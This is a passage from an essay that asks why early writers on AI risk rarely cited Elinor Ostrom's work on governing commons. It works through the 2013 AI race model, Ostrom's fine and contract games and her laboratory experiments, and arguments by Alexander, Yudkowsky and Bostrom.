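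The survey has several limitations. Janssen and colleagues had worked with Ostrom or studied under her, and they counted agreement with any of the three statements as a misunderstanding. The statement about the foremost thinking combines two claims, as some respondents complained, and a teacher with only an hour for the topic might choose Hardin's pasture as a starting point while knowing that Ostrom had answered him. Of the instructors they contacted directly, about a third replied, compared with only 5 per cent of the mailing list. The survey took place more than eight years after the prize and did not cover philosophers or AI researchers.

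Many more teachers put Hardin first (35 per cent) than said they knew of no alternative (10 per cent), so some of them must have known of other theories and given them less weight. The AI writers could have done the same. They may have heard that a political scientist won a prize for work on fisheries and irrigation without considering whether it applied to a race to build intelligent machines.

### The George Mason connection

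Ostrom was better known in some parts of economics. George Mason University in Virginia, one of the places where people knew her best, also had a direct link to the early writers on AI risk.

That link was the economist Robin Hanson. In 2006 he started the blog Overcoming Bias, where Eliezer Yudkowsky published many of the essays that later became the core of LessWrong. Those two sites and the later blog Slate Star Codex were the centre of the rationalist community. In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at length on Overcoming Bias how suddenly advanced AI might arrive. Hanson was also a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute until it closed in 2024, according to George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson*. Most of the papers in the sample came from that institute.

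Hanson's colleagues quickly praised the prize. Alex Tabarrok explained Ostrom's work in *Elinor Ostrom and the well-governed commons* (2009), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he wrote with Tyler Cowen, another George Mason economist. He said that Ostrom and her husband Vincent, also a political scientist, were both well known at the university. Each had been president of the Public Choice Society, whose members use economic methods to study politics, and his colleague Peter Boettke had just published a book on the Ostroms and their school of thought. Readers could get the main idea of *Governing the Commons* from Tabarrok's post in a few minutes.

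Cowen saw the choice of Ostrom as a move towards making the prize one for social science and not only for economics, as Good Authority's *More on Elinor Ostrom and Oliver Williamson* (2009) summarised it. He and Tabarrok later included her in their microeconomics textbook. According to a caption in the third edition, published by Macmillan, her study of forests, fisheries, oil fields and grazing lands "showed that sometimes tragedy can be avoided".

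Don Boudreaux, who also taught economics at George Mason, rebuked Levitt in a letter to the *New York Times* on the day of the prize. He argued that Levitt's remarks showed how narrow modern economics was (letter reproduced in John Locke Foundation, 2009). Paul Dragos Aligica, a former student of Ostrom's who was at the university's Mercatus Center, was not surprised by the award. He told Burke (2011), who profiled Ostrom for the International Monetary Fund, that her approach was among the most revolutionary the social sciences had seen in about 20 years.

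The George Mason economists had their own reasons to like her. Cafe Hayek compared her work with a 1963 lecture by James Buchanan, a founder of public choice who won the economics prize in 1986. Buchanan imagined a town that needs to drain a swamp to get rid of mosquitoes. No single resident gains enough to pay for the whole job, which a textbook would call a market failure. Buchanan thought the residents would keep looking for a larger arrangement that suited them all, and that economists ought to study whatever they came up with, as Ostrom had spent her career doing. Buchanan's collaborator Gordon Tullock had also caught Hardin in a mistake. In 1960, eight years before his famous article, Hardin argued from biology that unrestrained competition must end with a single victor. Tullock replied that the principle might explain why one kind of business replaces another, but not why one firm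 ends up with everything.

So by late 2009, Hanson's readers and his colleagues in Oxford could easily have heard the news through his own department. They could also have learned of Ostrom from Virginia Postrel, a journalist who wrote about technology and progress. Postrel had discussed Ostrom's work on fisheries in her book *The Future and Its Enemies*, as she reminded readers in *Bravo to the Econ Nobel Committee*, a post on the Dynamist Blog.

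None of this proves that people working on AI risk had heard of Ostrom. People do not read everything their colleagues admire, and it is unknown whether Hanson ever recommended her to anyone working on AI. LessWrong was less than a year old when she won the prize, and it is also unclear whether its members discussed it at the time. Even one early post about it would make ignorance a much less plausible excuse for the community as a whole.

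The way George Mason economists described Ostrom's work may also have made it look less relevant than it was. Boudreaux praised her for documenting that people privately solve problems "that textbooks insist can be solved only by government action". Tabarrok wrote of voluntary associations and concluded that private associations had often, though not always, avoided the tragedy of the commons. A reader worried about a race between superpowers could reasonably have dismissed this as libertarian economics. That reader would have been more interested in the courts, the state investigators and the tax-raising water district in Los Angeles, but her admirers at George Mason did not stress them.

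### What unfamiliarity leaves unexplained

Unfamiliarity with Ostrom's work is most convincing as an explanation for the 2013 race model. The paper was written by a mathematician and two people who worked mainly on philosophy and existential risk, who would have had to look outside their own fields to find her. The explanation also fits the LessWrong note of 2015, since someone who had read *Governing the Commons* would surely have named it there.

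Ostrom's obscurity in other fields is a weaker explanation for later writing. An outsider might never have come across her name before she won the Nobel prize, but afterwards anyone who looked up how to avoid the tragedy of the commons had a good chance of finding her. If Bostrom and Dafoe still did not know her work in 2018 and 2019, that was partly because they had not looked for it.

In *An alternate ending to the tragedy of the commons*, the writer Nadia Asparouhova said she had recently read *Governing the Commons* and was recommending it so enthusiastically that she decided to write up its main points. She mentioned Ostrom's 2009 Nobel prize, so even after Ostrom had won it, Asparouhova expected the book to be news to her readers. The Mercatus Center's *Elinor Ostrom’s Governing the Commons*, by contrast, credits Ostrom with changing the way economists think about common-pool resources.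 That claim is more plausible for economists who study such resources than for the profession Levitt described.

Unfamiliarity therefore probably explains much of the omission, more for the philosophers and mathematicians than for Dafoe, and more in 2013 than in 2019. The omission also seems less peculiar to AI risk, since people with much better reasons to know Ostrom's work had missed it too.

Economists had missed her even though she had been publishing on shared resources for decades and had served as president of a society that many of them belonged to. *Henderson, Smith on the Nobel and Its Implications for Economics*, a post on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, blamed the profession's narrow idea of method and said that economists who had not heard of her should be embarrassed. If the post is right about the cause, AI writers who borrowed their tools from economics may have overlooked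 her for the same reason.

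## The appeal of formal models

Another possible reason is that these writers preferred formal models to case studies. Mathematicians and analytic philosophers tend to start from a few stated assumptions and derive a result that holds wherever the assumptions do. *Governing the Commons* instead uses case studies to identify eight features of institutions that have lasted, and Ostrom would not even call these features necessary for an institution to last.

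There is little direct evidence of such a taste. Oxford's record of the 2013 race model lists all three authors, Armstrong and colleagues, under the Faculty of Philosophy, which shows where they worked but not what they had studied. They come closest to stating a preference in a footnote to the report, where they list several ways to make the model more realistic, such as giving the teams vaguer information or different degrees of hostility, and then write that "the simple model is enough to gain useful insights". The model itself is better evidence of their aims.

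### How the race model works

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s, where s is the winner's own safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

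A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues noted that enmity between teams might be greater than 1, but left such cases out.

The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score. If µ is 10, differences in skill are usually larger than that, so a team gains little by skimping on precautions. If µ is close to 0, skimping decides the race, and the only equilibrium is to take no precautions.

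In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Since all the teams are in the same position, the task is to find one safety level that no team would want to leave if all the others chose it. Suppose a single team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

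- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. A win is worth s to the team, and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so taking the win from a rival is worth the difference, se. The team therefore gains εse/µ.
- It already had a 1/n chance of winning. If it wins, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, by ε. The team therefore loses ε/n.

At equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety, because s cannot be higher than 1.

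With five teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. Halving the enmity to 0.5 doubles the safety level to 0.8 and cuts the risk to 20 per cent. Keeping enmity at 1 but reducing the number of teams from five to two removes the risk.

Formal models are attractive because one short formula can show how much hostility and extra competitors increase the danger in any AI race that fits the model's assumptions. The fishers' rota at Alanya, which Ostrom described, works for nets at fixed sites along one stretch of Turkish coast.

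### Why knowing more makes the race worse

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams can take more risk when each learns its own capability but not the others'. In that case, the best safety level for a team with capability c is c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. With five teams and e = 1, that is c/5. The strongest possible team, with a capability of 2, chooses 0.4, the same level every team chose when no team knew any capabilities, including its own. All the weaker teams choose lower safety levels because they know they are probably behind.

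If every team knows every team's capability, only the top two matter. If the leader is 0.3 ahead and e = 1, the runner-up can win only by being at least 0.3 less safe. When the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, the runner-up would have to drop to 0, where winning means certain disaster, so it has no reason to try. If the leader chose a higher level, the runner-up could win with a safety level above 0 and would gain by doing so. The leader's safety is therefore limited by its lead, which averages one third among five teams with µ = 2.

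The formulas give these risks of disaster for five teams with µ = 2:

| What the teams know | e = 1 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 60% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 66.7% | 44.4% |
| Everyone's capability | 67.2% | 45.2% |

At full enmity, knowledge adds about seven percentage points to the risk. At half enmity it more than doubles the risk, so friendlier teams lose most of the benefit of being friendly. The report suggests that getting teams to "lock up their private knowledge" might sometimes help, though it says outsiders would probably have little influence over that.

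Later work supports part of this. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager modelled races between states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They found that when states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but cut safety drastically in order to win if they turn out to be close. The risk in their model was usually lower when capabilities were public than when each state knew only its own. In the 2013 model, the risk is slightly higher with public capabilities in both columns of the table, although it can be lower when µ and e are both small. Armstrong and colleagues allowed for such differences in the abstract of the 2016 journal version, which offers the findings as a guide only if they "persist in more realistic models and analysis".

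*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some evidence from people. They played a game of at least five rounds in which unsafe moves sped up a player's progress but added to that player's risk. Their unsafe choices depended on how the race was going, not on the size of the risk or their general appetite for risk. This fits the idea that people who know they are behind become reckless, although the danger in this game fell only on the reckless player rather than on everyone.

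### What the model leaves open

The safety level of 0.4 is bad for all five teams. Each would have a one in five chance of winning at any level they all chose. At 0.4, each team has an 8 per cent chance of building a successful AI (one fifth of 40 per cent). If all five chose complete safety, each would have a 20 per cent chance. At 0.4 they lose most of their chance of success and gain no advantage over one another, like the two herders when they both overgraze.

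An agreement on complete safety would tempt the teams to cheat. The report does not calculate the gain from cheating, but it follows from the assumptions. If the other four teams kept to the agreement, a team that cheated would do best by lowering its safety to about 0.7. It would then win 35 per cent of the time and succeed in 70 per cent of those cases, which raises its overall chance of success from 20 to 24.5 per cent. The agreement raises each team's chance of success by 12 percentage points and cheating would add another 4.5, so a modest penalty might be enough to deter cheating, if somebody could detect it in time and enforce the penalty.

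Ostrom spent her career studying how people who share a resource make and enforce agreements. The race report mentions agreements only in passing, and each team in its model decides only how safe to be. A team cannot negotiate or sign an agreement, inspect a rival or punish one. The modeller sets the level of enmity at the start, and nothing the teams do can change it. None of the refinements listed in the footnote would let the teams change the rules either.

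"Racing to the Precipice" does recommend changing the game, but it leaves the changes to people outside the race. It says that enmity "is something that we can work on", where "we" does not mean the competing teams, and that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage groups to merge. This is a natural way to write for funders and policymakers, but Ostrom had criticised the same habit in advocates of both state control and privatisation.

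In *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, Ostrom (1998) broke situations of this kind into seven parts, including who takes part, what they can do, what they know and what they stand to gain or lose. Each part has a matching type of rule, which the participants can often change themselves. The advice in the race report fits this scheme fairly well, since merging teams changes who takes part, secrecy changes what they know, and lower enmity changes what they stand to lose. Ostrom would also have asked which team would propose the change, who would pay for it, and why the rest would comply.

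Formal models can address these questions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds to the same race model an agreement the racers could make among themselves to give away part of any enormous profits. In *AI arms race*, a 2017 discussion of the model on LessWrong, a reader asked Armstrong what he thought of adding a government regulator. Ostrom had already published a calculation of how such a regulator changes a two-player game.

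### The herders and the fallible official

Ostrom's calculation is in *Reflections on the commons*, the opening chapter of *Governing the Commons*. It starts from the two herders' game, in which each herder gets 10 if both hold back and 0 if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, that herder gets 11 and the other gets −1. Ostrom then added a government agency that imposes a 2-unit fine on anyone who overgrazes.

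An agency that never makes a mistake solves the problem. A herder who overgrazes while his neighbour holds back now earns 9 instead of 11, which is less than the 10 he would earn by holding back too. If the neighbour overgrazes, the herder loses 2 by doing the same but only 1 by holding back. Each herder therefore does better by holding back, whatever the other does. Ostrom thought people who recommended central control usually had something like this model in mind and rarely counted the cost of running the agency.

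She then let the agency make mistakes. Suppose it judges each herder correctly 70 per cent of the time. It fines 70 per cent of those who overgraze and, by mistake, 30 per cent of those who don't. On average, a herder who holds back pays 0.6 in fines and one who overgrazes pays 1.4, so the payoffs become:

| | B holds back | B overgrazes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 9.4, 9.4 | −1.6, 9.6 |
| A overgrazes | 9.6, −1.6 | −1.4, −1.4 |

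If B holds back, A earns 9.6 by overgrazing and 9.4 by holding back. If B overgrazes, A loses 1.4 by doing the same and 1.6 by holding back. Both herders overgraze again, and since they also pay fines, they end up worse off than they were without a regulator. (Ostrom's text gives the loss as 1.6 in an older printing, but the diagram beside it has the correct figure of 1.4.)

The fines change the herders' behaviour only if the expected fine for overgrazing exceeds the expected fine for holding back by more than 1, the amount a herder gains by overgrazing. If the agency is right with probability y, the difference is 2y − 2(1 − y), or 4y − 2. That is greater than 1 only when y is above 0.75, the threshold Ostrom gave.

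The accuracy threshold depends on the size of the fine. If the fine were 4, an agency that was right 70 per cent of the time would succeed, because a herder would earn 8.8 by holding back and 8.2 by overgrazing. But each honest herder would lose 1.2 on average to undeserved fines. The game therefore doesn't prove that a fallible regulator must fail, only that it can leave people worse off than having no regulator. That possibility is easy to forget when a model reduces regulation to a single term.

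Ostrom's alternative gave the herders another move, which was to negotiate a contract before the season starts and hire someone to enforce it. Either herder can veto a proposal, so they will agree only to split both the grazing and the cost of enforcement equally. They will sign as long as each one's share of that cost is below 10, the difference between what each earns when both hold back and when both overgraze. If the talks fail, they play the original game and have lost nothing. She compared the enforcer to the private arbitrators that businesses use and the officials that sports leagues employ.

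This comparison favours the herders, because Ostrom let the government agency make mistakes but used the standard assumption that a binding contract is always enforced. She argued that herders who use the same meadow every year watch each other anyway and have reason to report a breach, so the enforcer of their contract would have better information than the agency. That is plausible for a meadow, but it is an empirical claim that the game does not establish.

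Ostrom wrote that the contract was one way out, not the only one, and that both policy analysts and formal theorists had almost totally ignored it.

### Capability and conduct

Ostrom's irrigators did better when they could see what their neighbours were doing, while the teams in the race model do worse when they can see how close their rivals are to building the AI. These findings are compatible because the first concerns knowledge of conduct and the second concerns knowledge of capability. In an AI race, knowledge of conduct would mean knowing whether a team is taking the precautions it promised to take. The race model varies only what the teams know about capability, and its teams make no promises that others could check.

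Knowing what others are doing matters most to people who will behave well as long as others do. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes such firms. When the danger of disaster is high compared with the profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the firms cannot reliably see who has stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each keeps going and hopes the others will give up first. Better monitoring would help these firms for the same reason that the annual pumping reports helped the water producers of Los Angeles.

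Monitoring does not always work, even in Ostrom's own models. *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom 2002) describes a game she had developed with Franz Weissing to model water theft on irrigation systems. The game has several equilibria, and in some of them monitoring is useless or makes things worse. Theft stays low only if people gain enough from catching thieves to make monitoring worth the effort.

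In an AI race, it may also be hard to reveal how a laboratory behaves without revealing how capable its system is. An inspector who checks that a laboratory has tested its system properly will probably learn what the system can do. If the inspector shares this with rivals, the runner-up may find out that it is only slightly behind. A good agreement would have to let rivals confirm that the tests took place without learning the results. Neither the race model nor the irrigation studies solve this problem of rule design. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which cites the 2016 version of the race model, argues that a race is likely to promote secrecy, and this may make the problem even harder.

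### Tokens, talk and fines

Ostrom also tested formal predictions in the laboratory. Her main results appeared in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992), an article in the *American Political Science Review* that examined whether people could keep agreements that no outsider enforced. The title alludes to Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that covenants without the sword are only words. Unlike the 2013 race report, the article cites a lot of game theory, including two papers by John Nash and work by Reinhard Selten, John Harsanyi and David Kreps.

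In the basic experiment, eight people each received 10 or 25 tokens per round. A token could earn a fixed amount in a safe activity or go into a common pool, where the return on every token fell as the total rose. The pool's earnings above the safe return were proportional to X(72 − X), where X was the total number of tokens in it, so the group would earn the most by putting in 36.

A selfish player considers only his own part of the loss. Adding a token to the pool earns him an amount proportional to 72 − X but lowers the return on the tokens he already has there. If each of the eight players invests x tokens, then X = 8x, and the gain equals the loss when 72 − 8x = x, so x = 8. The Nash equilibrium is therefore a total of 64 tokens, at which the group earns about 39 per cent of the possible surplus. This derivation is similar to the one for s = µ/(en) and no harder.

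The experimenters then changed the rules. In some sessions the players could meet and talk, once or before every round, but their decisions stayed anonymous and nobody enforced what they had agreed. In others they could pay a small fee to impose a fine on another player. Game theory predicted that neither change would matter. Talk is cheap, and nobody should pay to punish a cheat when the benefit goes mostly to others. The results for groups with 25 tokens each, as Ostrom summarised them in 2002, were:

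| Rules | Share of the possible surplus | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 21% | – |
| One discussion | 55% | – |
| Discussion before every round | 73% | – |
| Fines, no talk | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion, then fines | 85% | 67% |
| Discussion, then a vote for their own system of fines | 93% | 90% |

Her 1998 paper puts the first figure slightly below zero and the one for repeated discussion at 62 per cent, so the order of the figures is more reliable than their exact values. Fines without discussion did more harm than good. Players used them too much, and a few seem to have fined cooperative players in blind revenge for fines they had received. Discussion worked even though players could see only the group's total and could not tell who had cheated. A remark such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to make the cheat return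 to the agreement.

The discussions did more than spread information. When an experimenter called Moir told the players which joint strategy would earn the most, their behaviour changed for only one round. They seem to have needed to make the agreement themselves and to see that the others were keeping it.

Six groups held what Ostrom called a constitutional convention, where they could decide whether to have fines and how large to make them. The four that adopted a system of fines earned 93 per cent of the surplus before fees and fines, and broke their agreements only 4 per cent of the time. The two that declined earned 56 per cent and had a defection rate of 42 per cent. This is the best result but also the least certain, because the groups chose for themselves whether to have fines, and groups that can agree on a system of fines may be better at cooperating anyway.

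Later experiments found more support for the effect of talk than for the effect of punishment. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes research by Ostrom and others in which players moved figures around a screen to collect tokens from a shared supply. Cason and Gangadharan (2016) found in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* that discussion alone improved cooperation considerably, while letting players punish one another did not improve it, with or without discussion.

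When players could not talk, conventional theory predicted group results well. The average group with 10 tokens per player came close to the Nash prediction, although hardly any individual played as predicted. Ostrom compared these conditions to large, unorganised groups drawing on an international commons. A reader worried about a worldwide AI race could therefore have cited her in support of keeping the pessimistic model.

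### Which form of the explanation survives

Ostrom used formal models, contrary to the claim that AI writers ignored her because her work was informal. She published games with numerical payoffs, solved for their equilibria and tested them on paid volunteers. She was still using such games in 2005, when she analysed one first in a basic form and then with a norm and monitoring added (Ostrom 2005). When the race report came out, a formal treatment of how rivals might keep an agreement had been available for more than twenty years.

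Early writers on AI risk may still have thought Ostrom's work was informal. A philosopher who knew only of her Nobel Prize and her eight principles, which look more like a checklist than a theory, could have concluded that her work offered nothing a modeller could use. This is plausible, but it mostly means that they did not know her work well.

The later papers are also evidence against a general preference for mathematics. Dafoe's research agenda is full of historical cases. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues mainly in prose, through thought experiments and examples. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*, which these writers cited more than any other work on cooperation, has some payoff tables but consists largely of stories about bargaining, threats and promises. If they could learn from Schelling, the lack of equations in *Governing the Commons* would not have put them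 off.

A narrower version of this explanation does apply to the race model, because the choice of problem probably kept Ostrom out of the 2013 report. Armstrong and colleagues took the rules as fixed and asked how much danger followed from them. That problem has a neat answer and needs no research on how people change rules, so they had no reason to look for any. By the time such research would have helped, they had finished the mathematics and were listing implications. Other modellers later added agreements to the race without giving up formal methods, both in the windfall paper and in a line of evolutionary models and simulations. But the choice of problem cannot explain why Bostrom and Dafoe, writing about institutions in ordinary prose five years after the report, also left Ostrom out.

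## Distrust of local and informal institutions

When Bostrom wrote about institutions in prose, he could have recommended any kind, and he chose stronger policing and global governance. Perhaps he and the writers around him did not trust smaller institutions. If they believed that competition eventually destroys the arrangements people make among themselves, they would have looked for an authority above all the competitors, or for ways individuals could escape, and would have had little reason to read Ostrom's work on Swiss meadows and Spanish canals.

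The evidence for this explanation comes from Scott Alexander, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Bostrom, whose arguments have less in common than it suggests.

### Alexander's gardener

*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) uses Moloch, a god of child sacrifice in a poem by Allen Ginsberg, as a name for competition that makes everyone sacrifice something they value. Rationalists call this a multipolar trap. The essay's fourteen examples include arms races, sweatshops, scientific publishing and the US Congress. It reached people who worked on AI risk, and one writer at the Future of Humanity Institute mentioned that the institute might study the idea under a more respectable name.

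The argument has six steps:

1. In any intense competition, somebody finds an advantage in giving up something that everyone values. A clothing manufacturer, for example, cuts wages.
2. Rivals have to do the same or lose to those who do.
3. Once they have all done it, nobody is ahead any more and what they gave up is gone.
4. Four things have held this process back so far: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination.
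5. Technology will weaken the first three, and coordination will not make up the difference. The organisations that coordinate people consist of people who compete for jobs and status, and a community that restrains itself still has rivals outside.
6. Only a power above all competition can therefore protect what people value. Alexander called it "a Gardener over the entire universe" and hoped that it would be a superintelligent machine that shared human values.

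Ostrom's cases count against the second step. An irrigator who sees his neighbour stealing water can report him instead of stealing too. Rivals have to copy the first cheater only if they can't stop him.

Alexander wrote that governments work through agreements and a means of enforcing them, and that many other things have both, including social codes, gentlemen's agreements, guilds, traditions, friendships and religions. He pointed out that students who shun cheats have a rule and a punishment without any help from a teacher. This is very close to what Ostrom meant by an institution, and it shows that he did not think informal institutions were worthless.

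He even imagined informal enforcement working far too well. In one of his examples, every citizen of a country must give himself electric shocks for eight hours a day, and all the others must kill anyone who refuses, complains or fails to enforce the rules. Everyone hates the system but keeps it going, without a dictator. In *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, on the blog Nintil, a blogger with more faith in markets replied that such a citizen could tell his family what he thought of the rules. They would be unlikely to kill him, and the idea could spread from friend to friend until nobody enforced the rules. Ostrom's experiments, in which talk alone raised cooperation, lend this reply some support, although many hated regimes have survived private criticism.

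The same blogger thought Alexander's models left out too much. He argued that people care at least a little about others, that most real dilemmas repeat, and that whether jurisdictions race to the bottom is an empirical question. He cited research that had found no such race on pollution. He also mentioned readers who saw perverse incentives everywhere after reading Alexander, whereas he had started to see cooperation everywhere after reading *The Voluntary City*, a book on private solutions to urban problems co-edited by the George Mason economist Alex Tabarrok.

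Alexander described a trade-off in political systems between tyranny and failure to coordinate. With someone in charge of everything "you risk Stalin", and with nobody in charge you fall into every coordination trap. He wrote that the United States uses several levels of government, checks and balances and "a couple of other hacks", while Saudi Arabia puts one man in charge. He then discussed the case for monarchy, which is that a king has already won every competition and no longer has to compete. Some readers objected that a king depends on generals and officials and must keep competing to hold his throne.

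Ostrom spent much of her career studying what Alexander called hacks. Pomona College's *Ostrom on Public Goods* (2024), a set of course notes, describes polycentric governance as a search for alternatives to both no regulation and outside coercion. Alexander recognized that such alternatives existed but discussed them in only one sentence.

### The Filter Pact

One of the fourteen traps came from *The Non-Libertarian FAQ*, which Alexander wrote about five years before reposting it on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in 2017. In this trap, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each earns $1,000 a month, less $1 for every farm that pollutes the water. A filter costs $300 a month. If all the farms use filters, each makes $700, and if none do, each makes nothing. But a farmer who disconnects his filter saves $300 and loses only $1 through his own pollution, so he gains $299 whatever the others do.

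In Alexander's fish farming example, the farmers sign a Filter Pact. One of them, Mike, refuses and makes $999 while everyone else makes $699, so the others start to disconnect their filters too. The most profitable solution, according to Alexander, is for a farmer called Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten force against anyone without a filter. Alexander chose fish farming because waste drifts across property lines, so dividing the lake into private plots wouldn't work. That left him with coercion, which Hardin had also proposed for air and rivers.

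The pact contains no inspections and no penalties. In the later rationalist essay *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi summarised the story as fishermen failing because they cannot punish those who don't filter. On Alexander's figures, a fine of $300 a month would remove the temptation not to filter. Each farm is $700 a month better off when everyone filters than when nobody does, so the thousand farms could spend up to $700,000 a month on inspection and enforcement before the agreement stopped being worthwhile. Ostrom's herders, who hired their own enforcer, were in the same position on a smaller scale.

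The city of Hawthorne was the holdout in West Basin, as Mike was in Alexander's story. The other water producers relied on a court to bind Hawthorne, without following its example or giving anyone absolute power. Alexander was right that an agreement needs force behind it, but the farmers in his story could have had options besides an unenforceable pact or a king.

He might have accepted this. In the same text he wrote that he knew of no loophole-free protection against such harms except government "and things that are functionally identical to it", and he gave the example of a neighbourhood association with rules, dues and penalties. By that standard many of Ostrom's commons have governments, so he and Ostrom disagree mostly about terminology.

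They also disagree about the facts. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander replied "Empirically, no" to the suggestion that the farmers would keep a pact that benefits them all, and added that fishermen wreck wild stocks of cod and salmon "all the time". His main evidence is the collapse of the northern cod fishery off Canada. That collapse was real, and Ostrom had studied failed fisheries herself. But the fishers of Alanya had designed a working system with no quota from the state, and *The Environmental Optimism of Elinor Ostrom* includes a chapter on Pacific salmon as an unusual case of polycentric governance with indigenous participation. Alexander called government the one organisation with a track record of solving this sort of problem, but Ostrom had published the track records of several others more than twenty years earlier.

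This is the best evidence for the explanation, because here a writer considered whether users could govern themselves and said they could not. But he was arguing against people who thought that government could do nothing right, and he did not claim to prove that government always does better than the alternatives. When he reposted the text, he noted that it no longer fully reflected his views.

### Yudkowsky's advice to individuals

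In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky asked when a person can expect to do better than the experts and institutions around him. He started from financial markets, where an amateur can rarely spot an underpriced share because professionals would already have bought it and driven up the price. The book is about "a generalized notion of efficient markets", which he used to guess where society will pursue a widely shared goal effectively.

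He gave three main reasons why a bad state of affairs can last:

- The people who decide are not the people who benefit.
- The people who decide cannot reliably get information that others have.
- Everyone is stuck in one Nash equilibrium when a better one exists.

He put the most weight on the last of these. Suppose scientists all submit their papers to an overpriced journal because everyone else reads it. They would be better off if they all moved to a cheaper one, but anyone who moved alone would lose readers. Thousands of people inside such a system may know what is wrong with it, but none of them can gain by trying to fix it.

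An individual can still sometimes do better. Yudkowsky's wife had severe winter depression, and an ordinary light box had not helped, so he filled their home with far more lamps, although he had found no study that tested this. He concluded that people should assume neither that experts have already tried everything nor that they are fools. In the chapter *Living in an Inadequate World*, he warned readers against seeing the same failure everywhere. He added that people usually learn that a system is broken from those who suffer in it, and seldom need theory to find out.

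This argument doesn't require a central authority, so Yudkowsky's book fits the explanation only as a guide to how individuals can escape bad equilibria. His three reasons even suggest that Ostrom's institutions should do well. In her long-lived commons, the people who live under the rules also make them, so the decision-makers benefit from their own decisions. The users watch one another, so they do not lack information. The West Basin contract gave users a way to move from one equilibrium to another, because it required no cuts until most of the water rights were covered. A similar contract would also work for the scientists.

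His examples also suggest that he did not distrust local arrangements. He criticised American health care, medical research and venture capital, which are large and mostly formal systems. His book deals mainly with what one person can do and why whole societies fail. It contains little about groups of a few hundred people who change their own rules, and most of Ostrom's evidence concerns groups between the scale of one person and that of a whole society.

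### From the singleton to global policing

Bostrom had argued for central coordination well before he wrote about AI races. *What is a singleton?* (Bostrom 2006) introduced the term "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top level. Bostrom wrote that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. One reason he gave for wanting a good one was that it would solve coordination problems that "may be unsolvable" in a world with many independent agencies at the top.

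The claim is cautious and concerns only the top level. A world with a singleton could still let every village manage its own forest, and Ostrom's larger cases were also organized in layers. But she never suggested that those layers needed a single authority at the top, and the Los Angeles basins were managed without one.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far, most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asked what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

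Bostrom argued that research may produce a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and that an invention cannot be undone. Today's world would probably not survive one, because policing and global governance are limited and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Stopping all research would itself be a disaster, and changing people's motives would seldom be enough. A general solution therefore needs policing that can reliably stop any individual and global governance that can reliably stop any state. Both take so long to build that they might have to exist before anyone knows of the danger. Bostrom left open whether such a technology is really there to be discovered, and whether the benefits of this solution would outweigh its harms.

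His reason for giving up on changing people's motives shows how much his thinking differed from Ostrom's. He imagined an action that saves each person who takes it a fraction X of their yearly income but ruins civilisation if half the world takes it. He guessed that half the world would take it for a saving of perhaps less than 1 per cent. If people became twice as altruistic and refused until the saving reached 2 per cent, that would help only when the saving was between 1 and 2 per cent.

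Everyone in this example weighs his own income against the harm and decides alone. Ostrom had found that people will often make a substantial sacrifice if they can see others doing the same. The West Basin producers agreed to give up more than a quarter of their water, which no plausible level of altruism would explain. But they could meet and sue one another, which eight billion people can't do, so her finding would not save Bostrom's imaginary world. It does suggest that X depends on institutions as well as on character. Bostrom touched on this in a note, writing that a small increase in benevolence might tip society into a more cooperative equilibrium that would support stronger governance.

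Bostrom was more confident about states. He wrote that with effective global governance the solution to a dangerous arms race "becomes trivial", because the authority forbids the weapons. Ostrom had used her game with the fallible official to warn against that step, though Bostrom's condition that governance be "effective" allows for most of her point. Bostrom also warned that despots might become impossible to remove, that conformity might spread, and that if a pernicious ideology took over a world government, no rival would be left to show a better way.

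### The forests that survived

Bostrom wrote that no human civilisation seems to have destroyed itself with its own inventions. In a note, he listed some possible local exceptions from the geographer Jared Diamond's *Collapse* (2005). Diamond argued that the people of Easter Island and the Ancestral Puebloans of Mesa Verde cut down their forests and then suffered environmental collapse. Bostrom gave no example of a community that had kept its forest.

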